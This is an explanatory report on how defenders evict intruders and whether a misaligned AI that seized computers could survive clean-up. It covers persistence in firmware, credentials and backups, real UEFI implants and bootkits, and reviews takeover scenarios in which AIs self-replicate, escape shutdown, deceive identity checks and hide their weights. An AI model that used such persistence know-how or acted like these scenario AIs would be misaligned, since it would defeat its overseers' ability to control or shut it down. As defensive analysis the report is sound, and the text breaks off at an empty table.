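# Whether an AI that seizes computer systems could keep them after defenders clean, rebuild or replace them

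## How defenders remove an intruder and where malicious code can survive

In computer security, remediation is everything defenders do to remove an intruder and restore systems they can trust. It can range from restarting one machine to discarding all of an organisation's computers and building a new network. Defenders have learned how to do this against criminals and foreign intelligence services, and they would have to do much the same against an AI. Scenarios of AI takeover often have a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) break into computers, networks or infrastructure, and many end once it has seized them. How much the AI would still control a month later depends on what defenders wipe, rebuild or unplug in the meantime, and on what they miss.

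A foothold is one machine, account or device through which an intruder has access. Persistence is the intruder's ability to keep that access, or automatically regain it, after a restart or a clean-up. It often comes from an implant, which is malicious code or hardware left in a system to give continued access, but a stolen administrator password can provide persistence without one. Firmware is software stored on a device's own chips that runs before or beneath the operating system. It is an attractive place for an implant because it stays in place when the power is off and, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) notes, its owners may rarely or never update it.

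### One server, from alarm to recovery

NIST's current guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), divides incident response into three functions: Detect, Respond and Recover. Respond includes both containment and eradication. According to the guidance, teams usually finished this work within a day or two when the previous edition came out in 2012. Recovery now often takes weeks or months.

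Defenders first have to decide whether unusual activity is an intrusion, because administrators also do unusual things at night. *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024), written for US civilian agencies by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), tells analysts to rule out a colleague running updates remotely. If the analysts rule that out and declare an incident, they copy the affected server's memory and disk as evidence. Then they search the logs to find out how the intruder got in, which accounts the intruder used, and which other machines the server has been communicating with.

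Containment means stopping the incident from spreading. The team can cut the server off from the network, block the suspicious address and change administrators' passwords. Some intruders watch the defenders and change their methods when they see a reaction, so CISA wants the team to understand the intrusion as fully as possible before acting. But the intruder can break into more machines while the team watches. Nelson and colleagues leave each organisation to decide how to balance these risks.

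Eradication removes what lets the intruder get in and stay in. On the file server, that means deleting the malware (in practice, usually by wiping the disk), disabling the stolen accounts and fixing the flaw that let the intruder in. During recovery, the team checks the backup for signs of compromise before restoring the server from it, checks the restored server before reconnecting it, and keeps monitoring for the intruder. If the intruder turns up again, CISA's playbook calls for a return to analysis, and the cycle repeats with a wider scope.

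### Seven rungs of remediation

Both documents present the clean-up measures mostly as lists. The measures, ordered roughly from the shallowest and least disruptive to the deepest and most disruptive, are restarting, patching, changing credentials, reimaging, reflashing, replacing the machine, and rebuilding the whole network.

A restart clears the machine's working memory, including any malicious code that exists only there, but code on the disk loads again. The restart also destroys evidence, so responders copy the memory first.

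Patching closes the flaw an intruder used but doesn't remove anything the intruder has already installed, so a system compromised before the patch stays compromised. For this reason, CISA's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), a joint advisory by the cybersecurity authorities of five countries, tells defenders who are patching to check whether internet-facing devices have already been compromised.

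Changing credentials (passwords, keys, certificates) stops an intruder from logging in with stolen ones, which requires no malware. In a typical Windows network, central servers called domain controllers issue digital tickets that let users into other machines. These tickets are secured with a key derived from the password of a special account, krbtgt, and an intruder who has that key can forge them. The account's previous password also remains valid after a reset, so the CISA advisory calls for two resets, with a pause for the first change to reach every controller. If the intruder has copied the whole password database, every user needs a new password. Changing credentials doesn't remove malicious code from the machines, and that code can capture the new passwords as people type them.

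Defenders usually remove an intruder by reimaging the machine, which means wiping its disk and reinstalling its software from a trusted copy. This removes any malicious code in the operating system or installed programs, but it doesn't change the firmware or accounts stored on other machines. If the trusted copy contains the flaw that let the intruder in, reimaging restores that flaw.

Defenders can reflash a chip, which means overwriting its firmware with a trusted version. This removes an implant from that chip only, and a server has many chips with their own firmware. Defenders also need a trusted version of the firmware and a way to write it that does not depend on software the intruder controls.

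Replacing a machine disposes of every chip in it. Nelson and colleagues say this may be necessary for all the compromised systems when the intruder is highly sophisticated and "the full scope of their tactics is not revealed". Defenders can then justify the expense without finding an implant in any chip, because they don't know everything the intruder did. CISA's playbook requires defenders to rebuild hardware whenever the incident involves a rootkit, meaning malware that hides by altering the system that would report it. Read literally, that goes further than many cases need, because many rootkits live in the operating system and a reimage clears them. Even a new machine is at risk if its owners restore an infected backup onto it or connect it to a network whose accounts the intruder still controls.

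The most thorough option is to rebuild the whole network from trusted copies, with new accounts and keys and with nothing carried over unchecked. This removes whatever the intruder left inside the network, but it doesn't secure suppliers and outside services or recover data the intruder has already taken. If the intruder is an AI, copies of its weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) could also remain on machines elsewhere.

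A more drastic remedy does not always include the lesser ones. For example, a company can replace a server but leave a stolen password valid.

### Where the code can sit

Most malware is a file on a disk, but a routine clean-up can miss malicious code stored elsewhere.

Boot firmware sits below the operating system and is the first software a computer runs when it starts. On modern machines this is usually UEFI, which loads the operating system and is stored in a small memory chip on the motherboard called SPI flash. LoJax, discovered in 2018, is a well-known UEFI implant. Many servers also contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a separate small computer that lets administrators control the server remotely even when it is off. *Turn Your Platform into a Fortress of Resilience*, a summary of NIST's guidelines by the firmware company AMI, lists storage devices, network controllers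 and graphics processors as other parts whose firmware needs protection.

Firmware in these other components can be easier to compromise than the main boot firmware. MITRE's *Pre-OS Boot* (2019), an entry in the US non-profit's widely used catalogue of intruders' techniques, warns that such components may lack the main firmware's integrity checks and that malicious code in their firmware can survive a reimage of the disk. MITRE also describes bootkits, which alter the sectors of the disk that the computer reads before the operating system loads. Wiping the whole disk removes a bootkit, but reinstalling the operating system may not if it leaves those sectors untouched.

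| Where the code or access sits | What it can survive | Lowest rung that clears it |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Patching, new passwords | Restart |
| Disk, including its boot sectors | Restart, patching, new passwords | Reimage, with a wipe of the whole disk |
| Accounts, passwords and keys | Reimage, and even replacement of the machine | Change credentials, all of them together |
| Boot firmware (UEFI in SPI flash) | Reimage, a new disk | Reflash |
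| Management controller (BMC) | Reimage, switching the server off | Reflash of the controller's own firmware |
| Firmware of disks, network cards and graphics processors | Reimage, reflash of the boot firmware | Reflash of that part if its maker provides a way, otherwise replacement |
| Backups | Everything defenders do to the live machine | Rebuild from an older clean backup or from the makers' original software |
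| Neighbouring devices (routers, printers, forgotten servers) | Everything defenders do to the first machine | The rung that each device needs, or a rebuild of the network if nobody knows which devices are affected |

Patching is missing from the right-hand column because it removes no code. It still belongs in nearly every clean-up, because an intruder can break into a wiped machine again if the old flaw remains.

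To choose a clean backup, defenders must know when the intruder arrived, and they learn that from logs. The five-nation advisory recommends keeping logs for at least a year. If an organisation has only three months of logs and the intruder arrived five months ago, it has to guess which backups are clean.

Defenders tend to pay less attention to neighbouring devices than to servers. According to the CISA advisory, old servers that were partly retired but never switched off are easy and safe places for an intruder to stay. Malware can also survive in the firmware of network equipment. MITRE gives the example of Cyclops Blink, which persisted by altering the legitimate firmware of the devices it infected.

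Older evidence suggests that intruders seldom go beyond the disk's contents to attack firmware. In its catalogue of attack patterns, MITRE says that the complexity of attacks on component firmware limited them to a few victims, citing a 2015 Kaspersky report. Stopping after reimaging is therefore a reasonable risk for an ordinary criminal intrusion, because few human attackers have the skill and resources to attack firmware. The risk would grow if AI made that skill widely available.

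### Why partial clean-up fails

Suppose the intruder at the electricity company has three footholds: the file server, an engineer's laptop and a service account, which is an account used by programs rather than people. On Monday the team reimages the server. That night the intruder logs in to it with the service account and reinstalls the malware. On Tuesday the team changes the account's password, and the malware on the server captures the new one. On Wednesday the team cleans the laptop. Each step was correct, but the intruder still has the server and the account. If the team had removed all three footholds in one coordinated operation, with the network cut off while it worked, the intruder would have had no foothold left to return from.

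CISA's playbook describes this pattern, in which intruders with several backdoors "hop back into 'clean' areas" when defenders don't remove them thoroughly enough. NIST's recovery guide lists footholds that aren't malware: a service account with administrator rights, a forgotten administrator account, a management tool with software already installed on every machine, and a component of the system that issues authentication certificates. An intruder who holds any of these can keep access through an otherwise thorough recovery.

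An intruder with many footholds is also harder to remove completely. Suppose the team has a 95% chance of finding each foothold, independently of the others. If there are twenty, the chance of finding them all is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36%. In practice, the chances are not independent. If the intruder put the same malware on all twenty machines, finding one copy will probably lead the team to the rest. If the intruder deliberately used different methods, the team may be good at finding some kinds of foothold and miss nearly all of the others.

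A half-finished clean-up also warns the intruder. The CISA advisory lists the usual mistakes. Defenders block the address that the malware contacts, and the intruder, who can easily get new addresses, switches to one that nobody is watching. Defenders reset a few passwords early, and the intruder uses others, creates new accounts or forges authentication tickets. An intruder who knows the defenders are coming may hide better or do more damage, for example by setting off ransomware.

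Some practitioners distinguish eradication, the removal of malware and other technical traces, from eviction, a coordinated effort to remove the intruder and prevent a return. CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool*, released in July 2025, takes a description of what an intruder did and assembles a removal plan from a database of more than 100 countermeasures. Jermaine Roebuck of CISA told MeriTalk that organisations had struggled for years to identify the right steps and put them in the correct order.

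### Why defenders cannot be sure they have finished

Under CISA's playbook, defenders move from eradication to recovery if continued monitoring finds no new hostile activity. The rule is reasonable, and there may be no better one, but it tests only for activity, so it would miss an implant that does nothing for six months.

Security software normally runs inside the operating system, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1542 Pre-OS Boot* says that such software will not detect malware in the layer beneath. MITRE says that fully removing a bootkit may be difficult unless the organisation suspects that the intruder used one. Defenders must therefore often decide on suspicion alone whether to go beyond reimaging the disk and reflash the firmware, and the tools already on the machine may give them no reason to be suspicious.

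Defenders also have to work out how far an intrusion has spread. Nelson and colleagues call estimating an incident's magnitude one of the most challenging parts of responding to it, and they warn that a superficial search can let the intrusion continue indefinitely on machines nobody is monitoring. CISA (2024) tested a US federal agency by sending in a red team, specialists who break in with permission to expose weaknesses. The agency had not been collecting, keeping or analysing its logs well, and it understood the full extent of the compromise only after running full diagnostics on all its logs from individual machines, the internal network, outgoing traffic and logins. A real intrusion would be harder to scope, because a red team can tell its hosts afterwards what it did and a real intruder leaves no such record.

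Official wording reflects the uncertainty. CISA published advice on removing the intruders behind the SolarWinds campaign, a large espionage operation discovered in 2020. In *CISA Releases Eviction Guidance to Help Organizations Remove Russian State-Sponsored Threats*, Goldstein (2021) said the advice was meant to reduce the likelihood that an intruder keeps a foothold, but he did not promise removal.

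When malicious code reappears after a clean-up, it can be hard to tell whether the intruders broke in again or had kept a foothold. Sophos' *Tales from the Trenches* describes an organisation that had closed the intruders' ways in and changed its credentials, which seemed to have evicted them. Two months later, its monitoring software detected a backdoor called PlugX running on one system. The investigators suspected that the intruders were trying to get back in, and thought they had probably turned to a backdoor because remote logins now required a second proof of identity. But the same alarm could have come from a foothold that the first clean-up missed. After a new break-in, defenders have to find and close the hole it used, whereas a leftover foothold means they have to search the rest of the network again.

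## Whether a takeover needs lasting control or one decisive disruption

After an attempted AI takeover, defenders would need to know whether the machines they had missed were still useful to the AI. That would depend on what the AI needed the machines to do, and for how long.

### Three uses of a seized system

An AI might seize computers to run on them. A model runs only where its weights are loaded onto suitable hardware, so until it reaches its aim, it needs some machines that defenders haven't found or can't switch off. Those machines can change over time. If new copies start faster than defenders remove old ones, the AI could lose every machine within a day of taking it and still be running years later.

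An AI might instead take over infrastructure and keep it working, as leverage or for production. For leverage, it could threaten to cut off a city's water, but the threat lasts only as long as the AI can carry it out. If engineers disconnect the pumps from the network and work them by hand, the threat is gone, even if malicious code remains on every computer in the waterworks. Production usually requires control for longer. An AI that uses a factory to build robots has to control the factory, its power supply and its deliveries until it has enough robots.

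The AI might instead break infrastructure once, so that nobody can organise a response. It would then need control only until the destructive command has run, and evicting it an hour later would not prevent the damage. But the damage has to last long enough for the AI to finish what it is doing before people can interfere.

Writing on AI takeover often doesn't distinguish between disabling computers and controlling them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines AIs infiltrating the world's computers until they can "disable or control" most other people's equipment. Defenders would need to repair a disabled machine, which the AI couldn't use either, whereas a controlled machine would still work but need cleaning.

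### Why clean-up fails in the scenarios, or never starts

In one of the two endings of AI 2027, the best-known scenario, nobody tries to clean up. The scenario, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which in this ending keeps using a misaligned model despite warnings. In August 2027 officials agree to have an emergency shutdown system for data centres where anything looks suspicious, but they never use it against the AI. By December the company's newest model, Agent-5, could plausibly attempt an open coup, but people could probably still "pull the plug", so it works through politics instead. It gains influence and then factories, mostly with permission, and by the end of 2028 the factories are making a million robots a month. In mid-2030 its successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

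That successor, Consensus-1, arrives in 2029, when the United States replaces Agent-5 throughout its data centres under international monitoring. This is the closest the story comes to a clean-up. But the American and Chinese AIs have designed both the new model and its hardware, and Consensus-1 inherits their goals, so the replacement fails in the same way as reimaging a server from an infected copy.

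In two variants of the story the AI does spread, and cost and politics hinder the clean-up in both. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) describes AI systems copying themselves between cloud servers from mid-2026, reaching about 100,000 copies by that November and 1.7 million by mid-2027. Governments target the most harmful copies first, because removing all of them would mean shutting most data centres. In November 2026 about 70% of the copies exist to earn money, and they spend most of it on more computing power, so much of the clean-up consists of finding out who is renting servers. Cloud companies have to verify their customers' identities, but many AIs get past the checks by hacking, or by paying or deceiving people. After a much stronger model escapes, the United States and China introduce secure hardware to cut rogue AIs off from computing power. The escaped AI's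 successor then negotiates a settlement that gives it territory in space.

*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, written at the start of 2026, describes an AI with willing hosts. Facing shutdown, Agent-4 copies its weights to a few cryptocurrency-mining farms and regional cloud companies, then publishes them. More than a dozen governments choose to run it and refuse to let American auditors inspect their data centres. Wiping a machine does not help if its owner will reinstall the AI the next day. The story ends with a treaty that switches off about 90% of the world's AI computing power while factories spend nearly a year making enough chips that can run only an agreed model. Even then, intelligence agencies can only hope that undeclared hardware stays below 5% of the total. This is the most thorough clean-up in any of the scenarios, and it happens with the agreement of the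 AIs, which had put their own chance of takeover at about 10%.

Karnofsky grants that if the AIs' intentions became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few places that hold most of the servers. He therefore expects the AIs to seek a "headquarters", meaning property where they can run servers safe from shutdown. Human allies might rent it, a government might protect it, or the AIs might secretly use a company's server farm while it appears to be working normally. Only the secret use of a company's servers is an intrusion that defenders could clean up in the usual sense.

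He thinks a modest amount of property could be enough because of his estimates of how much computation an AI needs. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 a second. The computation used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year. But running that many at once would take hardware on the scale of the largest data centres, which is hard to hide, so a hidden headquarters would probably have to start much smaller.

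In Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the decisive attack is on people rather than computers. According to the study guide Books That Slay's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies Summary and Analysis*, an AI called Sable expands quietly through scams, remote work, bribery and criminal networks. It then designs a pathogen to weaken human control while leaving infrastructure intact, so the machines keep running while the people who would clean them fall victim. The attack is not quite a single disruption, because the pandemic comes in several waves, according to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

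The page *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* on the book's website argues that locking down the internet and DNA laboratories would not matter in the long run, because a superintelligence would find another way. It might, for instance, buy robots and have them build a secret laboratory. This may be true of a sufficiently superior AI, but the same argument could be made against any defence, so records of past intrusions can't test it.

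### What officials lacked in the Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND, a US research organisation, asked officials and analysts to respond to such a crisis in its Robot Insurgency exercise, which began in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 players acted as senior national security officials advising the president.

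In the first turn, a cyberattack of unknown origin on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and their goals are unknown.

In all four runs, players wanted to shut down infected machines and disconnect critical infrastructure. They had no list of what to unplug first, and no good way to switch off the riskiest systems without switching off the rest. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into machines, in case compromised machines did not respond to commands. Players in every run also wanted backups for resetting infrastructure, because the original systems might be hard to recover. They wanted ways to attack the agents too,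 and their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In one run, players pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telecommunications they would need to coordinate these responses.

Many players in RAND's exercise thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. That is good evidence that governments are unprepared, but weak evidence about whether an AI could keep the machines. RAND's designers had decided in advance how far the agents had spread, and the runs ended with recommendations, before anyone had to carry out a clean-up. The opening attack was also far from decisive, since the government could still meet and give orders. The crisis worsened in the second week because the agents were still spreading.

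In two runs, the players disagreed over whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines. Some objected that civilians might wreck systems needed to end the crisis, in which case panicked defenders would cause some of the disruption themselves.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a sequence of failures. Harmful activity has real-world effects, these spread, and intervention fails, which leads to a civilisation-scale catastrophe. The outcome becomes existential, meaning extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's future, only if preservation or recovery also fails. Defenders therefore have two chances to prevent an existential outcome, one before the catastrophe and one during or after it.

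| Scenario | What the AI seizes | How long it holds it | What defenders do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, ending in takeover | Its developer's data centres, then government and factories, mostly with permission | About two and a half years, to mid-2030 | Leave the emergency shutdown unused |
| Ånestrand | Cloud servers, rented or hacked | From mid-2026 until a settlement by early 2028 | Remove the worst copies, check cloud customers, introduce secure hardware |
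| *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* | Willing governments' data centres, and military software through back doors | About two months before a settlement | Demand inspections, then switch off most AI computing power and replace chips |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, as told by Books That Slay | Its developer's systems, then money, influence and access to laboratories | Through a quiet expansion that ends in a pandemic | Fail to stop the expansion |
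| Karnofsky | Servers and property for a headquarters, then other people's equipment | Until the AIs can overpower humanity, with no date given | Shut down the AIs they notice, and hesitate to attack the headquarters |
| Smith and colleagues | Vehicles, robots, water and power systems, factories | At least a week when the exercise ends | Recommend disconnection, targeted shutdown and backups |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | No particular system | Until intervention has failed | Intervene early, then preserve or rebuild what they can |

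### Severity and persistence

*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, scores 12 such scenarios from the literature for severity and persistence, each on a scale of 0 to 100. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard the harm is to interrupt.

They derive three degrees of loss of control from these scores. A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain, and its economic damage falls below the threshold US agencies use to define a national-level event. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. *Strict* loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction. The boundaries are deliberately approximate.

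In this taxonomy, persistence refers to the harm, while in computer security it refers to the intruder's access. Either can persist without the other. If an AI releases a pathogen through a hijacked laboratory and defenders wipe every copy of the AI an hour later, its access has ended, but the harm may be almost impossible to stop. Conversely, a dormant implant in a forgotten printer may provide access for years, even though it has done no harm so far. Outside this discussion of the taxonomy, this report uses persistence in its computer-security sense.

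Existing definitions of loss of control disagree about whether the loss must be lasting. Stix and colleagues find that the International AI Safety Report requires there to be no clear path to regaining control, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible. An AI that held a power grid for a month before engineers evicted it could therefore meet the European definition but not the report's. The taxonomy leaves out human disempowerment as too uncertain to place. Sienicki and Sienicki include permanent disempowerment among their endpoints and note that it need not begin with an acute disaster. If a society gradually handed its decisions to AI, there might never be an intrusion for defenders to clean up.

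### Time to the aim and time to eviction

When the AI has to hold systems, the main question is whether it can reach its aim before defenders evict it. To evict it, defenders need time to notice the intrusion, work out how far it has spread, and remove it. According to NIST, recovery from an ordinary incident now often takes weeks or months. In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-5 and its successor need about two and a half years. Defenders who noticed at the start and cleaned up at close to the usual pace would evict them long before then, but in the scenario defenders never notice the intrusion, so they never start to investigate or remove it.

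Even after defenders notice an attack, they may not know who is behind it. Players in the RAND exercise favoured mobilising against China if China was responsible, and cooperating closely with it if a rogue AI was. They couldn't easily do both, and the agents keep spreading while defenders try to identify the attacker.

A short attack can end before a clean-up is under way. According to the *Hugging Face incident report* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's agents began attacking the AI company Hugging Face on 11 July 2026, and the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended the next day. An AI that could reach its aim in a day would not need malware that survives a computer being wiped and reinstalled. An AI that needed factories to reach its aim would gain very little from a day's access unless it could use that day to slow the defenders down.

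### What survives a 99% clean-up

The odds against a complete clean-up, worked out earlier for twenty footholds, get worse as the AI takes more machines. If each of n footholds survives with probability s, independently of the others, at least one survives with probability

1 − (1 − s)^n.

With 300 footholds and a 1% chance of survival for each, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. To bring that down to 5%, defenders would have to cut each foothold's chance of survival to about 1 in 5,800.

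This argument that the AI would persist is weaker than it looks, because the expected number of survivors (n times s) is only three machines out of 300. The chance that more than ten survive is below one in a thousand.

The answer also depends heavily on the assumption that each implant survives or fails independently. Suppose the AI put the same implant on all 300 machines, and there is a 1% chance that the defenders' tools can't detect it. The expected number of survivors is still three, but there is a 99% chance that none survives and a 1% chance that all 300 do. Real intrusions would fall somewhere between this case and full independence.

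A second clean-up helps less than the formula suggests, because whatever survived the first is likely to be something the defenders' methods can't detect, and it may have spread in the meantime. If the two clean-ups were independent, each foothold's chance of surviving both would be 0.01 × 0.01, and the chance that any of the 300 survived would fall to about 3%.

Three surviving footholds would give the AI little control. One might be a router and another an office laptop, neither of which could hold the weights of a large model or run a power station. To control a power station, the AI would need access to particular machines, enough authority to operate them, and staff who couldn't switch to manual control. After a clean-up, the passwords would have changed and people would be watching. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, Agent-4 treats copying its weights out of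 the company as a last resort, because it would then have little computing power and no powerful allies.

An AI could still spread again from a single survivor. Karnofsky argues that if defenders restrict AI to a small part of the world's computers and leave the rest open, a single AI could hack a few servers, earn money and rent more. METR (2024) saw no decisive barrier to rogue agents multiplying until they matched the labour of thousands or millions of people. There could also be many survivors, since a 99% clean-up of the 1.7 million copies in Ånestrand's scenario would leave 17,000. These would be running copies, not just footholds, although the hardware they need would make them easier to find than an implant in a router.

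### Whether one blow could be enough

A single disruption could be enough if people needed the broken systems to recover. Engineers can't easily restore a power grid without communications, and communications need power. To rebuild computers, defenders need clean copies of the software and a trustworthy way to distribute them. If the AI destroyed enough of these at once, eviction might take years instead of months. The AI could then lose the machines it used for the attack, as long as it kept a few hosts that nobody was in a position to search. A pathogen could have the same effect by killing or incapacitating the people who know how to make the repairs. An AI that wanted only destruction would not need to survive, and 3% of the rogue AIs in Ånestrand's scenario have destructive goals.

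Severe damage, however, falls far short of permanent defeat. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that populations are dispersed and some could adapt even after an unprecedented disaster, so anyone arguing that extinction would follow has to show why intervention and recovery would both fail. The AI would also depend on much of what it had broken, because its servers need electricity, spare parts and eventually new chips. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, few if any robots can repair overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. One reader replied that robots would soon be able to do these jobs, and if so, the objection would weaken.

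The scenarios that end in human defeat mostly assume this dependence. Consensus-1 attacks after years of robot production, and Sable pushes for robotics and automated laboratories, then chooses a weapon that spares infrastructure. In both stories, the AI prepares for a long time before its decisive attack, and defenders could in principle have interrupted that preparation.

An AI that struck earlier would have to build its own means of powering and repairing its machines before they failed. Suppose its data centre could run for six months without outside fuel or repairs, and people needed two years to restore the grid. Unless the AI secured its own power and maintenance within those six months, it would stop running eighteen months before people restored the grid.

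## Implants in the boot firmware of computers

Defenders often do no more than reimage a compromised computer, so an AI that expected this would want some footholds in places that reimaging doesn't touch. The best documented of these is the SPI flash chip that holds a computer's boot firmware. Security companies have reported finding at least four families of implant there on victims' machines. All four could survive replacement of the disk, but the companies confirmed each on only a handful of computers.

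### How firmware puts malware back on a clean disk

When a computer starts, the boot firmware gets the memory and other hardware working, loads its own small drivers, chooses a disk to start from and runs the loader on that disk. The loader starts Windows or Linux, and most security software starts after that.

Malicious code in the flash chip therefore runs when nothing is protecting the files on the disk. It can write a program there and arrange for Windows to run it. If technicians fit an infected laptop with a new disk and install Windows from a trusted copy, the firmware can write the malware to the new disk the next time the laptop starts. The implant described in Kaspersky's *MosaicRegressor* worked this way. It put a program in the Windows startup folder and replaced the program if someone deleted it.

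### LoJax

LoJax was the work of Sednit, also known as Fancy Bear, which the US Department of Justice blamed for hacking the Democratic National Committee before the 2016 election. According to *LoJax* (2018), a paper by ESET, the Slovak security company that discovered the implant, most of the targets were government bodies in the Balkans and in Central and Eastern Europe.

Sednit copied the idea from LoJack, a legitimate anti-theft product made by Absolute Software. A thief may wipe a stolen laptop or change its disk, so LoJack had a module in the firmware that could reinstall a small program, called the agent, when the machine started. The agent contacted the company's server, which helped the owner find the laptop. Many manufacturers shipped laptops with the module already in the firmware, inactive until the customer turned it on. Sednit took a 2008 version of the agent and changed a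 few tens of bytes, mainly so that it contacted Sednit's server instead. Many antivirus products treated LoJack as trusted, so the altered agent was less likely to raise an alarm.

Another security company, Arbor Networks, described the altered agents in May 2018. An agent on its own is an ordinary file, and reinstalling Windows removes it. ESET didn't know how the attackers had installed the agents, though one of Sednit's usual backdoors was the obvious guess. Then its researchers found some of the agents alongside a tool that recorded details of the computer's firmware. On one system they also found a tool that copied the contents of the flash chip and another that wrote an altered version back.

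The second tool contained the malicious firmware module. The researchers extracted it and searched the data that customers' computers had sent back from the company's new firmware scanner. They found the module on at least one machine, which is the evidence that Sednit had installed it successfully. They could search for the module only because Sednit had not deleted its tools. They never learned for certain how the tools had reached the computers, and they thought most machines with the altered agent had probably never had the module.

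The version of Sednit's tool that researchers recovered would have failed on a properly configured modern machine. A computer's chipset, the chips that connect the processor to its other parts, can block unauthorised changes to the boot firmware, but only if the firmware switches this protection on correctly. Assuming Sednit used the recovered version, ESET concluded that the victim's firmware had not switched the protection on correctly, or that the chipset predated a stronger protection introduced around 2008. Secure Boot, which checks the signatures of startup software, would not have stopped LoJax, because it treats the contents of the flash chip as already trusted.

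LoJax is stored in the flash chip, so reflashing the chip removes it but replacing the disk doesn't. An ordinary firmware update may also remove it if the update rewrites the whole region that holds the boot firmware. In 2018, no security product could remove it automatically. According to the accompanying blog post, ESET's *LoJax*, someone has to reflash the chip manually with a clean image made for that motherboard, and the only alternative is to replace the motherboard.

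### Later implants in the flash chip

The Russian security company Kaspersky added a firmware scanner to its products in 2019 and first reported such an implant, MosaicRegressor, in 2020. Several dozen victims, including diplomats and non-governmental organisations in Africa, Asia and Europe, had received parts of this espionage software between 2017 and 2019. All had some connection to North Korea. Kaspersky found the firmware implant on the computers of only two victims. The attackers had adapted code that leaked in 2015 from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold surveillance software. It remained unclear how they had installed the implant, but they might have needed physical access to the machines.

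The scanner also detected MoonBounce in 2021. Kaspersky attributed it to APT41, a Chinese-speaking espionage group, and found it on a single computer, though several other machines on the same network had ordinary malware. MoonBounce and the programs it loaded ran only in memory, so a search of the disk would not have found them. Defenders have to reflash the chip or replace the motherboard to remove it, according to The Record's *New MoonBounce UEFI bootkit can't be removed by replacing the hard drive*.

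CosmicStrand is probably older than any of these. Attackers seem to have used it from the end of 2016, and the Chinese company Qihoo 360 described an early version in 2017, a year before the LoJax paper. Dark Reading's *Rare 'CosmicStrand' UEFI Rootkit Swings into Cybercrime Orbit* calls Qihoo 360's description the first official sighting of a UEFI rootkit. CosmicStrand infected Gigabyte and ASUS motherboards with the H81 chipset. The victims identified in Kaspersky's *CosmicStrand* were private individuals in China, Vietnam, Iran and Russia, with no apparent link to any organisation or industry.

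CosmicStrand could stay on a computer for the life of the motherboard, but it had to fetch its instructions from a server. Kaspersky knew of two server addresses, one that worked from December 2016 to June 2017 and another that worked from March to July 2020. Outside those periods, the implant would not have worked unless the attackers had other servers or versions that nobody has found. An AI's implant that relied on outside servers would have the same weakness. Some of those servers would have to survive the clean-up, or the AI would need another way to reach the implant.

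### Bootkits and implants on the disk

Bootkits sit on the disk instead of in the flash chip. Modern ones tamper with the operating system's loader, which the firmware normally finds in a small area of the disk called the EFI system partition. Replacing the disk removes them, and Kaspersky notes that formatting the existing disk and reinstalling the operating system typically does too.

The best-known example is BlackLotus, a bootkit that criminals offered for $5,000 in October 2022, according to IlSoftware.it's *Windows aggiornato ma ancora vulnerabile*. Schneier (2023), in *BlackLotus Malware Hijacks Windows Secure Boot Process*, distinguishes it from implants in the flash chip. But a new disk may not undo everything BlackLotus did, because it adds a cryptographic key, stored on the motherboard, that makes the computer accept the attackers' programs at later starts. The key can't run anything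 by itself, but defenders should delete it because it would help the attackers reinstall the bootkit.

In 2026 Kaspersky reported BlackX, a successor to the BlackLotus bootkit. Attackers had aimed BlackX at diplomatic organisations in Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan. They already had administrator rights on the machines and used the bootkit as a second, more persistent way in. According to TecnoAndroid's *BlackX, il bootkit UEFI che aggira Secure Boot con Baton Drop*, Kaspersky attributed BlackX to APT41 with medium confidence.

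Accounts differ on whether the attack succeeded. TecnoAndroid reports that it succeeded on fully updated computers whose administrators had not switched on an extra protection. The Turkish news report *Kaspersky, Orta Asya'daki diplomatik kuruluşları hedef alan BlackX'i tespit etti* carries a company statement that Kaspersky's software blocked it. Both accounts could be right if the bootkit got past Secure Boot but failed to disable the security software.

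HybridPetya locks a computer for ransom by encrypting the disk's index of where its files are. ESET's *Introducing HybridPetya* reports that someone uploaded samples to VirusTotal, a site for sharing suspicious files, in February 2025. The researchers saw no sign that anyone had used it in an attack, and they suspected it might be only a demonstration. It imitates NotPetya, the 2017 malware that caused more than $10 billion in damage. An AI that wanted one decisive disruption could use this kind of bootkit even though wiping the disk removes it, because wiping wouldn't restore the files.

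Code can also sit in the firmware of the disk. In 2015 Kaspersky exposed the Equation Group, an espionage operation that many researchers link to the US National Security Agency. One of its tools could rewrite the firmware of hard disks from several major manufacturers. Reimaging a disk would not remove such an implant, but replacing the disk would.

| Implant or bootkit | Year of public report | Finder | Where the code sat | Known victims | What removes it |
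|---|---|---|---|---|---|
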